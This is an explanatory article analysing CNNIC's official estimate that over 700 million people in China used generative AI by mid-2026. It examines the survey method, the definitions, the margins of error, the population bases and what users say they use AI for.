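# How many people in China use generative AI: the official count of 700 million and the evidence behind it

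## What the report said and who published it

On 29 September 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes China's official internet statistics, announced that more than 700 million people in China had used generative artificial intelligence (AI) by the middle of the year. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Its best-known form is chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. CNNIC put the penetration rate, meaning users as a share of the whole population, at over 50%. Both figures come from its *Generative AI Application Development Report (2026)*, which it presented in Beijing at what Xinhua calls the 2026 China Internet Infrastructure Resources Conference (*Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*, 2026).

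The count covers only generative AI, a distinction that headlines about "AI users" in China don't make. It leaves out people whose only use of AI is watching short videos picked by a recommendation algorithm. Short video had 1.07 billion viewers in December 2025, according to CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the 57th edition of its half-yearly internet statistics. A count of everyone who encounters any sort of AI would therefore probably be close to the number of people online.

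The total is also an estimate. Xinhua's Chinese dispatch, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), introduces the figure with 据测算, roughly "according to calculations", a phrase the agency's English version omits. CNNIC has no register of users to count, and its established method is to interview a sample of people by telephone and scale up the answers.

Searches up to early December 2026 found neither the full text of the 2026 report nor a 58th edition of the internet statistics. What is publicly known about the report therefore comes from summaries in the state media. The fullest summary is *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (郑, 2026), a China Central Television item on the website of China National Radio. It mentions "the latest survey data" but gives no sample size, interview dates or margin of error.

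### CNNIC and its two series

CNNIC opened in June 1997, according to its anniversary account, *Thriving after 20 Years of Efforts, Serving as Cornerstone of the Internet*. It runs China's national domain, .cn, and allocates IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network. The World Economic Forum's short profile, *China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC)*, lists internet surveys alongside those two duties. CNNIC answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and describes itself, in text reproduced on the jobs website Jobui, as a research institution directly under that ministry.

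CNNIC has done survey work since it was founded. The preface to its *第 52 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2023) says that state authorities decided in 1997 that CNNIC should lead a national survey of internet development, and that it became customary to publish results at the start and middle of each year. The ministry that oversees CNNIC has a stake in AI. It issued an action plan for AI in manufacturing with seven other departments, and it is first on the list of bodies that CNNIC thanks for guidance on the 57th report. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone has manipulated the count, but a high number is good news for the ministry, which is one reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

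CNNIC now publishes figures on generative AI in two series, a half-yearly statistical report and a yearly report on generative AI alone. The 57th statistical report came out on 5 February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), and contains a chapter on generative AI and an appendix on method. The previous edition of the yearly report dates from 18 October 2025, according to Huanqiu's *5.15亿用户超九成选择国产大模型,中国AI产业迈入应用新阶段* (2025). CNNIC's Policy and International Cooperation Institute published both the 57th statistical report and the 2026 AI report.

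CNNIC released its mid-year internet statistics on 21 July 2025, the date of Xinhua's *China has over 1.12 billion internet users, boosting prowess in culture, AI* (2025), and the AI report followed three months later. On the same schedule, the 58th edition of the statistics report was due in the summer of 2026. However, *9組のデータで見る中国インターネット発展の最新成果* (2026), a People's Daily Online round-up of internet statistics from 9 November 2026, still gives 1.125 billion internet users, the total for December 2025. The newest published definitions are therefore those in the 57th report, and readers have to assume that CNNIC still used them in mid-2026.

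### What counts as a user

The 57th report defines a user as anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months, so asking a chatbot one question in that time is enough. The products include chatbot apps and websites, assistants that phone makers build into their devices, and plug-ins inside other apps. CNNIC also defines generative AI broadly, as any AI that generates text, images, sound, video or code. It cautions in a footnote that people often confuse generative AI with large language models, the text-based systems behind chatbots, which are only one type.

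An internet user is a resident aged six or over who has gone online in the past six months. All the figures exclude Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The penetration rate is easy to misread because CNNIC calculates it differently for generative AI than for other online services. In its 57th report, CNNIC divides the number of generative AI users by the entire population, including people who are offline. For food delivery, games and shopping, it divides by the number of internet users. Huanqiu mistakenly reported the June 2025 rate for generative AI, 36.5%, as a share of internet users rather than of the population.

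Adding the 1.125 billion people online and 279 million offline in the 57th report gives a base of 1.404 billion for the "over 50%" figure, and half of that is 702 million. If the population has hardly changed since, the two headline figures together imply at least about 702 million users, and the share may be only slightly above 50%. As a share of internet users, the base CNNIC uses for food delivery, 700 million would be about 62%.

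The 57th report charts the penetration rates for December 2024, June 2025 and December 2025. The user totals for the same dates come from that report and from Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, which puts the increase in the first half of 2025 at 266 million.

| Date | Users | Share of population | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | – |
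| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 266 million |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 87 million |
| Mid-2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | at least 98 million |

The number of users more than doubled in the first half of 2025, then grew more slowly but still rapidly, by about 17% in the second half and at least 16% in the first half of 2026. The rise in the half-yearly increase from 87 million to 98 million is not good evidence of a new acceleration, because the last total is a round number with "over" in front of it, and sampling error in a telephone survey could alone produce a difference of 11 million.

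The number of generative AI users rose by 353 million during 2025, while the internet population rose by only 17 million, so nearly all of the new users must have already been online.

### The rest of the report

Much of the 2026 report concerns industry and infrastructure, not individual users. According to 郑's summary, China's computing capacity for AI reached 2,185 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in June 2026, up 177% in a year, and a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors had gone into service. People's Daily Online put capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September. Investors made 1,255 AI-related deals worth about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Among internet users, 38.7% had bought a smart device online in the past six months; 20.2% had bought a wearable and 18.2% a phone, tablet or similar product. CNNIC also counted more than 400 models of humanoid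 robot and over 120,000 high-quality datasets. The summary's main finding on individual use is that 76% of users have generative AI answer questions.

Some of these numbers don't match those that CNNIC published in February. According to the 2026 report, the first half of the year had 78% as many deals as all of 2025 and 182% as much investment. That implies about 1,609 deals and 137 billion yuan for 2025, whereas the 57th report gives 1,534 deals and 152.9 billion yuan. Late disclosures could explain the higher number of deals but hardly the lower investment total, so CNNIC has probably changed its data or its rules for what to include. Investment rose steeply on either basis, but the exact percentage is less certain.

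There is similar reason to doubt CNNIC's description of the smart device market as accelerating. In December 2025, 39.4% of internet users had bought "smart products" online in the previous six months, slightly more than the 38.7% in the new report. The two categories may not match exactly, but the comparison shows no sign of faster growth in the number of buyers.

CNNIC now says over 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" have adopted AI. In Chinese statistics, that term means firms with at least 20 million yuan a year in revenue from their main business. The 57th report cites a higher figure from the market research firm IDC, which put adoption at 47.5% of industrial firms in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024.

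IDC's figure counts firms that use large models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. CNNIC's counts larger manufacturers that use any AI technology, which should include older tools such as cameras that spot defects on a production line. CNNIC's share should be higher, because its category is broader and its figure is more recent, but it is lower. The most likely explanation is that the two figures rest on different samples of firms or different definitions of AI use. The 57th report does not describe IDC's sample, and the published summaries give no source for the 30%. The two figures therefore don't establish a trend, such as a fall in factories' use of AI between 2025 and 2026. Neither figure is part of the 700 million, which is a count of people.

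### Why the state counts users

CNNIC's figures for generative AI users go back at least to December 2024, before Beijing had a national target for AI adoption. The target came on 26 August 2025, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guideline, and the user count now serves as one measure of the policy's progress. According to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the policy promotes AI in science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The 57th report arranges its survey of AI applications under the same six headings, and 郑's summary of the 2026 report treats the guideline as the document that leads all other AI policy.

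The 700 million figure does not, however, measure progress toward the policy's numerical targets. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) calls for the adoption rate of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for China to enter a new stage of "smart economy and smart society" by 2035. Smart terminals are mostly physical goods. Huanqiu's *重磅发布!事关深入实施"人工智能+"行动* lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables.

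CNNIC's 50% for mid-2026 does not show how close China is to the State Council's 70% target for 2027. Both bodies call their rates 普及率, but they measure different things. CNNIC counts a person who types questions into a chatbot on an old phone as a generative AI user, even if that person owns no new-generation terminal. The owner of a connected car has such a terminal but may never have opened a chatbot. The sentence that sets the targets also does not specify whether the rate refers to people, households, firms or devices, which would make a great difference. In December 2025, for example, CNNIC found that 26.9% of internet users went online through wearables and 20.8% through smart home equipment, both far below 70%.

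Local governments have taken up the targets, and some have raised them. The Chongqing Municipal Government's December 2025 plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, aims for over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and over 80% by 2027. Such targets give officials at every level of government a reason to seek adoption figures and to choose the more flattering ones.

CNNIC's numbers reappear in other official publications. In June 2026 the National Data Bureau, the government agency for data policy, published its yearly report on "Digital China". According to *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布* (高, 2026), the report gives 457 million people who use AI to answer questions, 288 million who use it to generate pictures and video, and 184 million who use it as an everyday assistant. All three figures match the percentages in CNNIC's 57th report multiplied by its total of 602 million, so they are not an independent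 count.

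## How CNNIC's telephone survey arrives at the number

All of these official figures come from one telephone survey. CNNIC describes it in an appendix to the 57th report, which covers December 2025, and no later description is publicly available.

### From phone numbers to a national total

The survey covers residents aged six and over who have a mobile phone or a home landline, including shared phones in student and other dormitories. No single list contains all of these people, so CNNIC samples from two, one of landline numbers and one of mobile numbers. Many people with a landline also own a mobile, which gives them two chances of being called. Surveys of this type normally compensate by giving these people less weight. The appendix identifies this overlapping group but contains no rule for weighting it.

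CNNIC draws a separate sample in each of mainland China's 31 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities. Within a province, it divides the interviews among cities and prefectures. It allocates mobile phone interviews in proportion to the number of residents in each, and landline interviews in proportion to the number of people aged six and over who can be reached by landline.

Then CNNIC generates the numbers to dial. A Chinese mobile number has eleven digits, and the first seven identify the operator and the place of issue. For each city, CNNIC takes all the prefixes in use there, adds random four-digit endings, shuffles the list and works through it. It treats landlines much the same way but interviews only at residential numbers. Random dialling reaches people who appear in no directory, but a mobile prefix shows where someone got the number, which may not be where they live now.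 A worker who moved from Henan to Shanghai and kept the old number would turn up in Henan's sample, and the appendix does not explain whether CNNIC corrects for this.

Interviewers use a computer-assisted system, which typically shows them each question and stores the answers. The people who pick up the phone and agree to talk never exactly match the country's population, so CNNIC then weights the results to fit the population structure that the provincial statistics bureaus publish. For example, if people over 60 made up 20% of a province but only 10% of its interviews, each of their answers would count double. CNNIC adjusts for several characteristics at once but does not list them. It also uses annual population data for its half-yearly surveys and ignores the difference in dates, which should matter little because the population changes slowly.

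The survey leaves out people who can't be reached by phone. CNNIC assumes that very few of them use the internet and that it can ignore them, based on a study it did at the end of 2005 and the spread of phones since then. The assumption is reasonable for adults, since few people without a phone are likely to use a chatbot. It is weaker for young children, who may use AI on a parent's phone or a school tablet without having a number of their own. The 57th report's figure of 98.8% for mobile phone ownership can't show how many people the survey misses, because it comes from the same survey.

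### Whether the mid-2026 total uses this method

It is unclear whether the 700 million comes from a new round of interviews. CNNIC surveys in the middle of the year, and its *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), the edition for June 2025, covers generative AI. A similar round in mid-2026 would fit that routine. But the published summaries of the 2026 report give no interview dates, and the phrase "according to calculations" could equally describe a weighted survey result or a projection from older data.

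CNNIC very probably reused some December 2025 survey answers in its 2026 report. According to People's Daily Online, 76.0% of generative AI users use it to answer questions, 47.8% for pictures or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations. All four percentages match the December 2025 figures in the 57th report to the decimal. Even if people's habits had not changed, two separate surveys with about 10,000 AI users each would have about a one in fifteen chance of matching on any one of these percentages, and a tiny chance of matching on all four.

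Other figures did change, including the share of internet users who buy smart devices online, which fell slightly. This suggests that CNNIC had data from some newer interviews, unless it redefined the category. So the user total may rest on new data, even though the figures on what people do with AI do not.

Official publications have mixed survey rounds before. The National Data Bureau's report on 2025, as summarised by 高, gives user numbers for the end of the year alongside a 74.6% share of users under 40. That share is from June, and CNNIC's figure for December 2025 is 69.7%. The share of users aged 40 and over rose by 4.9 percentage points in the second half of the year to 30.3%, so it was 25.4% in June, which leaves 74.6% under 40.

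If the 700 million is a projection, the margin of error CNNIC gives for its survey doesn't apply to it, and the real uncertainty is greater. Otherwise, the December method is the best available guide to how CNNIC reached the number.

### What the six-month window does

CNNIC counts anyone who has used generative AI in the past six months, so the mid-2026 total should cover use from roughly January to June and exclude people who stopped before then. Someone who tried DeepSeek in February 2025 and then stopped using generative AI would count as a user in June 2025 but not in December. The total still rose from 515 million to 602 million between those dates, so new or returning users more than replaced those who dropped out.

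The window also includes people who use AI only occasionally, so the total is higher than it would be if the survey asked about the past month or week. CNNIC's published figures include no breakdown by frequency of use, so the 700 million can't be converted into a count of weekly or daily users.

Memory errors probably raise the count a little as well. Survey respondents tend to remember events as more recent than they were, so some people who last used a chatbot eight months ago will say they used one in the past six. The effect should shrink as regular use spreads, because people who used AI last week can easily answer correctly.

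### The same total on different bases

Of the 279 million people offline in December 2025, CNNIC estimates that 216 million were aged six or over, which leaves about 63 million younger children. The survey doesn't cover these children, but CNNIC includes them in the population it divides by, which lowers the penetration rate. The table shows how the rate changes depending on which December 2025 population is used as the base.

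| Base | Size | 602 million users (December 2025) | 700 million users | Users needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1.405 billion | 42.8% | 49.8% | 702 million |
| People aged six and over | 1.342 billion | 44.9% | 52.2% | 671 million |
| Internet users | 1.125 billion | 53.5% | 62.2% | 563 million |

When China passed the halfway mark also depends on the base. More than half of internet users already used generative AI by December 2025, so an "over half" headline could have appeared half a year earlier. An October 2026 article in 人民邮电报, a newspaper for the post and telecommunications industry, cites the theory of how innovations spread and treats 50% adoption as a sign that mainstream society has accepted a technology. Chinese society may well have accepted generative AI, but that does not depend on crossing 50%, since society was hardly different when the rate was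 49%.

Applying a percentage to the wrong base can cause large errors. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reported 515 million users for June 2025 and wrote that the technology reached 36.5% "of the country's internet users". But China had a little over 1.12 billion internet users at the time, according to Xinhua, and 36.5% of them would be about 409 million, 106 million fewer than TechNode's total. The correct share of internet users was about 46%.

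Huanqiu made the same mistake, as noted earlier. The wording of official announcements makes this an easy mistake. For example, Xinhua's English dispatch on that report gave a penetration rate of 36.5% "in China" without naming the base. China Daily (2025) was clearer about the December 2024 figure. It described the 249 million users as 17.7% of the total population, although it credited the number to the Internet Society of China.

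### Two official answers on internet use

The number of internet users also depends on the definition. For December 2025, CNNIC's 57th report gives the rate of internet use as the familiar 80.1% in the main text and 91.8% in a table at the back. The higher figure is for "individuals using the internet", an indicator that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses to compare countries. The gap of 11.7 percentage points amounts to about 164 million people.

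Leaving out children under six accounts for only a small part of the difference, since it raises the 80.1% to just 83.9%. CNNIC says in a note to the table that it calculated the higher figure by considering how other countries usually report the indicator and how people in China use the internet, but it doesn't give the calculation.

How China compares with other countries depends on which of the two rates is used. According to 王 (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, the ITU estimates that 76% of the world's people use the internet in 2026, with 93% online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. China is slightly above the world average on its domestic figure, but almost level with high-income countries on the international indicator.

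The higher rate would mean about 1.29 billion internet users, close to the 1.282 billion monthly mobile internet users that the data firm QuestMobile counted in June 2026, according to *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026). The same 700 million AI users would then be 54% of people online instead of 62%. But if CNNIC can arrive at two such different rates for something as established as internet use, its rate for generative AI, a newer and vaguer activity, could easily depend as much on what it counts as use.

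### What the margin of error covers

CNNIC states that percentages from its survey of individuals, such as the internet penetration rate, have a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence. This error comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. If CNNIC repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 0.64 points of the figure it would get by interviewing the entire population the same way. In a population of 1.405 billion, 0.64 points is about 9 million people.

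Readers have to work out the number of interviews for themselves. The appendix has a heading for sample size, but the text under it only lists the territory that the survey covers. For a simple random sample, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who answer yes and n is the number of interviews. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, which is about where the rate for generative AI now stands. Setting it to 0.0064 and solving for n gives:

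n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0064² ≈ 23,400 interviews

CNNIC may have held more than 23,400 interviews. Its sample is not a simple random sample, and weighting usually makes results less precise because a few heavily weighted answers can sway the total. If weighting and the rest of the design doubled the variance, CNNIC would need about 47,000 interviews for a margin of 0.64 points. If it held only 23,400 and left that extra variance out of its calculation, the real margin would be about 0.9 points. CNNIC could also have held fewer interviews, about 15,000, if it calculated the margin for an internet penetration rate of 80% rather than 50%, where the margin is widest.

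CNNIC says in a footnote to its chapter on small businesses that the survey included more than 10,000 company employees. The whole sample must be considerably larger, since it also includes schoolchildren, farmers, civil servants and pensioners. This is consistent with an estimate of 23,400 respondents but doesn't confirm it.

With a sample of 23,400, each interview represents about 57,000 people aged six and over. The difference between 700 million users and half the population is about 2 million people, or around 40 interviews.

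So sampling error alone could determine whether the estimate falls above or below half the population. If CNNIC's unpublished estimate is 702 million, the stated margin gives a range of about 693 million to 711 million, and the halfway mark is in the middle of that range. The whole range would be above half only if the estimate were at least 711 million, or 50.6%. CNNIC published the December 2025 rate to one decimal place but has given only "over 50%" for mid-2026, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is that high.

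The growth is much more certain. The difference between two independent surveys, each with a margin of 0.64 points, has a margin of about 0.9 points. The rate rose by at least 7 points between December 2025 and mid-2026, if both figures come from such surveys, and by more than 32 points between December 2024 and mid-2026.

Percentages of users are less precise than percentages of the population because they are based on fewer interviews. In a sample of 23,400, about 10,000 people would have been AI users in December 2025. The margin on the 76% of users who have AI answer questions would be about 0.8 points. People aged 60 and over were 5.1% of AI users, or perhaps 500 interviews, so margins for that group would be 4 points or more.

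### Errors outside the margin

The 0.64-point margin of error covers only random sampling error. It excludes errors that would remain even if CNNIC called ten times as many people, and some of those could be larger.

Refusals are probably the most important source of error. Weighting can correct for having too few older people in the sample, but it can't correct for a difference in interest in technology between older people who agree to an interview and those who hang up. Suppose that, among people of the same age and background, AI users were 10% more likely than non-users to complete the interview. A true rate of 47.6% would then appear as 50%, and the total would be too high by about 33 million, almost four times the stated margin. If they were 10% less likely, a result of 50% would mean a true rate of 52.6%, and the total would be too low by 37 million.

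The error could go in either direction. People who enjoy technology may be happier to answer questions about it, but they may also be better at screening out calls from strangers. The 57th report doesn't give a response rate, which would at least show how large this error could be. It could be much larger if only 5% of the people reached agreed to talk than if 60% did.

The survey may also miscount children. CNNIC found that people aged 19 and under made up 26.4% of generative AI users in December 2025, or about 159 million people. CNNIC does not explain in the appendix whether interviewers talk to a six-year-old directly or to a parent, or how they pick a respondent when several people share a landline. A parent may not know that a child has used a chatbot for homework, and the child may not admit it while a parent is listening.

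The result also depends heavily on how the question is worded, and CNNIC doesn't publish the questionnaire. "Have you used generative AI in the past six months?" would confuse some people who use Doubao every day but have never heard the term. More of them would answer yes if the interviewer named Doubao and DeepSeek as examples. A question about "AI" in general would also count people who were thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner or a voice assistant that only sets alarms. The Chinese state promotes AI heavily, so some respondents may also say yes to seem modern.

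The opposite error arises when people use generative AI without knowing it. The 57th report describes how Baidu, China's best-known search engine, rebuilt its results page so that an AI summary answers the query. The report gives 782 million search engine users for December 2025, 180 million more than the generative AI users in the same survey. Some of those 180 million must have read AI-written answers. It is unclear whether CNNIC's definition counts them as users, and many wouldn't have mentioned reading such answers to an interviewer anyway. A count of everyone who had received text from a generative model might have passed 700 million before 2026.

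### Swings between survey rounds

CNNIC's figures for older online services give some idea of how large these errors can be. The habits of hundreds of millions of people usually change gradually, so big jumps in the use of a mature service may come from the survey itself. For several services in the 57th report, the share of internet users who use them rises in December 2024 and falls a year later.

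| Service | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payment | 87.3% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Online shopping | 83.8% | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| Search engines | 75.7% | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| Online literature | 47.6% | 51.9% | 46.7% |
| Online travel booking | 46.6% | 49.5% | 45.8% |

Some of this is surely real. Chatbots now answer questions that people used to put to search engines, and CNNIC reports that AI search has drawn users away from traditional search engines. The shopping figure is harder to accept. By CNNIC's count, China lost about 38 million online shoppers in 2025, while the National Bureau of Statistics reported that online retail sales grew by 8.6%. The remaining shoppers may have spent more. But services as different as payments, novels and travel also rose together and then fell together, so it is likelier that the December 2024 sample contained unusually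 many active internet users, or that CNNIC changed how it asked its questions. Short video, food delivery and games were exceptions, and all gained users in 2025.

CNNIC also took its baseline for generative AI, 249 million users, from the December 2024 round, and it measures all later growth against that figure. If the sample overrepresented active internet users, the baseline was too high, and AI use has grown slightly faster since then than the official series shows.

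The share of internet users who shop online fell by 4.7 percentage points, or about 53 million people, nearly six times the stated margin of error. An error of that size in the mid-2026 count of generative AI users would put the true number anywhere between about 650 million and 750 million, which could be either less or more than half of China's population. It would still account for only a small part of the increase of 450 million in eighteen months.

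## What users say they use AI for

CNNIC's interviewers also ask people who use generative AI what they use it for. Answering questions is by far the most common use, named by 76.0%. That figure became the best-known finding about users when CNNIC repeated it in its 2026 report. CNNIC's 57th report lists six other uses for December 2025, and its 2025 AI report has almost the same list for June 2025.

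| Use | June 2025 | December 2025 | People, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 80.9% | 76.0% | 457 million |
| Images or video | 33.0% | 47.8% | 288 million |
| Text | 36.0% | 37.6% | 226 million |
| Work summaries, meeting minutes or slides | 29.7% | 32.5% | 196 million |
| Daily-life assistant | 30.0% | 30.6% | 184 million |
| Entertainment | 23.6% | 30.1% | 181 million |
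| Computer code | 10.3% | 10.8% | 65 million |

The seven numbers of people are CNNIC's percentages applied to its December 2025 total of 602 million users, not the mid-2026 count of 700 million. Three of the seven, for questions, images and daily-life help, appear in the National Data Bureau's Digital China report, as summarised by 高.

### What the shares measure

People could name several uses, so the December shares add up to 265%. The average user named between two and three of the seven. In June the shares added up to 244%, which suggests that people were using AI for more purposes by the end of the year.

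CNNIC doesn't publish how many people used AI for more than one purpose. But the 76.0% of users who asked questions and the 47.8% who worked on images or video add up to 123.8%, so at least 23.8% of users, or 143 million people, must have done both. No more than 52.2% can have used AI only to ask questions.

The shares don't show how often people do any of these things. Someone who asks Doubao thirty questions a day counts the same as someone who asked one question in six months, so the 76% figure doesn't mean that questions make up 76% of what people in China do with AI.

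The categories also overlap. Meeting minutes are text, and asking for a recipe could count as either asking a question or using a daily-life assistant. CNNIC doesn't publish definitions, so each respondent presumably decided where such cases belonged.

Two of the smaller categories look plausible next to other answers in the same survey, though they may not mean what their names suggest. In the survey, 32.5% of AI users said they used it for "work summaries, meeting minutes or slides", but company staff and managers, professional and technical workers, and staff of government and public institutions together made up only 29.0% of AI users in December. Some of the people who chose this category must therefore be outside those groups, such as students preparing slides for class or self-employed people writing up their accounts of the month.

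About 53 million internet users (4.7%) told CNNIC they were proficient at writing computer programs, and another 14.5% claimed basic ability. The 65 million people who had AI write or process code therefore include at least 12 million who don't consider themselves proficient programmers. This is unsurprising, because AI can write code from a description in ordinary language.

### Questions lost share while images gained

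The share of users who use AI to answer questions fell by 4.9 percentage points in the second half of 2025. If CNNIC interviewed around 23,400 people for each survey, as its stated margin of error implies, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 1.2 points. The number of people using AI this way still rose, from about 417 million to 457 million, because the total number of users grew.

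That increase of 40 million is less than half of the 87 million increase in total users. Perhaps many of the new users came to AI for pictures or entertainment. Some respondents may also have stopped thinking of their use as asking questions once they began giving the chatbot whole tasks. The published percentages fit either explanation.

The share of users who make images or video with AI rose by far the most, from 33.0% to 47.8%, or from about 170 million people to 288 million. That increase of 118 million is larger than the increase in all AI users, so if the figures are accurate, tens of millions of existing users must have started making images or video within six months.

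A change in wording may account for part of this. The category was "generate pictures, video" in June and "generate or process pictures/video" in December. The second version would include using AI to retouch a photo or remove its background, which is probably more common than making a picture from nothing. The category for text already included processing in June, and it rose by only 1.6 points. But entertainment rose by 6.5 points with hardly any change in its label, so some growth in playful uses of AI is likely to be real. CNNIC may also have shortened the labels for its charts, in which case the wording that interviewers read out might not have changed.

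### The 2026 shares are probably from 2025

There is probably no new information on these uses for mid-2026. The 2026 report's percentages for the four most common uses are identical to those for December 2025. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since all seven shares had changed by 0.5 to 14.8 percentage points between June and December 2025.

A reporting error probably isn't the cause, because the China Central Television item edited by 郑 and an October article in People's Daily both attribute the four percentages to the 2026 report. Most likely, the report reused the December answers. That would fit the television item's statement that the report draws on "the latest survey data" if CNNIC didn't ask about purposes again in 2026, since December's answers would then be the latest it had. Readers could still reasonably assume that a percentage published beside a user total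 for mid-2026 describes the same date, because the user total and list of purposes in the 2025 edition both came from the June 2025 survey.

The 2026 report's figure of 38.7% for internet users who had bought smart devices online seems to rest on newer data, because December's figure was 39.4%. It doesn't seem to come from June 2025 either. According to CNNIC's 56th report, 45.0% of online shoppers had bought a smart product at that time, and online shoppers were 86.9% of internet users, which works out at 39.1% of internet users.

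Older numbers are also still in use elsewhere. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies released its yearly report on China's internet on 4 November 2026, five weeks after CNNIC announced 700 million generative AI users. The news report by 欧阳 (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿*, gives the number of users as over 600 million, which is probably the December count.

Applying the December 2025 share of 76% to 700 million users gives an estimate of 532 million people who had AI answer questions in mid-2026. If the share had moved by another five points in either direction, the number would be between 497 million and 567 million. "About half a billion" is a safe description, but the 76% should be cited as a December 2025 figure.

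According to 郑's summary of the 2026 report, the number of times people used general AI assistants and AI office tools more than doubled in a year. The number of AI users rose by roughly 36% between June 2025 and mid-2026. If the doubling covers the same period and these apps gained users at the same rate, the average user used them about one and a half times as often as a year before.

General assistants are apps such as Doubao, which people use for almost anything, including asking questions. The summary puts this growth under the heading of daily-life assistants and office work, but more frequent use of these apps doesn't show that people have moved from asking questions to getting help with daily life. The share who named daily-life help hardly changed during 2025.

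The volume of text that AI models handle, usually measured in tokens (words or fragments of words), has grown even faster. According to CNNIC's 57th report, China's daily consumption passed 30 trillion tokens in June 2025, and the headline of 欧阳's article gives a figure of 140 trillion. These totals include what companies' software sends to the models, so dividing them by 700 million doesn't show how much each person asks.

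### What "answering questions" covers

"Answering questions" could mean checking a train time, working through a geometry problem or asking whether a rash needs a doctor. CNNIC's 2025 AI report includes more detailed results for one group, internet users under 18, from a national survey carried out in September 2024.

Of these young internet users, 15.2% had used generative AI to learn things outside the school curriculum, 10.8% to do homework and 10.6% to look up news or other information, while 10.4% had tried it just out of curiosity. Fewer had used it to write stories (7.2%), make videos (6.8%) or write and modify code (4.4%).

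These are shares of all young internet users, including those who had never used AI. Use was highest among senior secondary pupils, at 26.1%, so the overall rate can't have been higher than that. That means at least 41% of the children who had used AI had used it for homework, and at least 40% had tried it out of curiosity. The survey was done before DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, so use has surely grown a lot since then.

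Learning, homework and looking things up would probably all count as "answering questions" in CNNIC's main survey. Students make up 30% of its AI users, so schoolwork may well be a large part of the 76%. CNNIC's list has no option for people who were only curious. Many of them would probably choose "answering questions" too, since using a chatbot mostly means typing something and getting a reply.

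Conversation records can show what people ask and how often, which a telephone survey can't. The best-known study of this kind, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), covers a product that OpenAI does not offer in China. It used AI models to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Nearly 80% involved practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, or writing (including editing the user's own text). Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages.

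The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests for ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a plan, and 11% were neither and mainly expressed feelings or thoughts.

The 49% is a share of messages and CNNIC's 76% is a share of people, so the two figures are compatible. Someone who asks one question and then requests nine pieces of writing counts towards the 76%, although only a tenth of that person's messages are questions. CNNIC's category is also broader than any of the study's topics. It includes requests for facts, which fall under seeking information in the study, and requests for tutoring and health advice, which fall under practical guidance.

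The difference is even clearer for images. About 7% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 involved images or other media. At about the same time, CNNIC found that 33.0% of Chinese AI users had generated pictures or video. The comparison is rough because the apps and their users differ, but it shows how an activity that a third of users have tried can still be a small part of all use. The 47.8% for December may likewise include many people who make pictures only occasionally.

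### Have AI answers replaced search engines?

CNNIC's count of search engine users fell from 878 million to 782 million in 2025, possibly because people now ask AI instead.

| | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine users | 824 million | 878 million | 777 million | 782 million |
| Share of internet users | 75.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Generative AI users | – | 249 million | 515 million | 602 million |

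The whole fall in search engine users came in the first half of 2025, when search engines lost 101 million users and generative AI gained 266 million. DeepSeek and Doubao spread during the same period, and the timing supports the idea that AI drew people away from search. In the second half, however, search engines gained 5 million users while AI gained another 87 million. If AI were steadily replacing search, the number of search users should have kept falling.

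Measuring from December 2024 also exaggerates search engines' loss of users, because that month's survey found unusually high use of many online services, including search. Online novels lost 10.8% of their users in the first half of 2025, nearly as much as the 11.5% that search engines lost, though few readers are likely to have given up novels for a chatbot.

Comparing December 2025 with December 2023 avoids the odd survey in between. Over those two years, the shares of internet users who read novels, shop, book travel, hail cars or see doctors online each fell by less than 1.5 points. The share who use search engines fell by 6.2 points, from 75.7% to 69.5%. If it had stayed at 75.7%, search engines would have had 852 million users at the end of 2025, 70 million more than CNNIC found. That shortfall of 70 million is a better estimate of the unusual loss than the drop of 96 million during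 2025.

AI is the obvious possible cause of the fall in search engine use, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The share of internet users who use search engines also fell in 2022, by 5.2 percentage points, before chatbots were widely used in China, and it later recovered. The lower level in 2025 has appeared in two surveys in a row, so it is less likely to be a sampling error.

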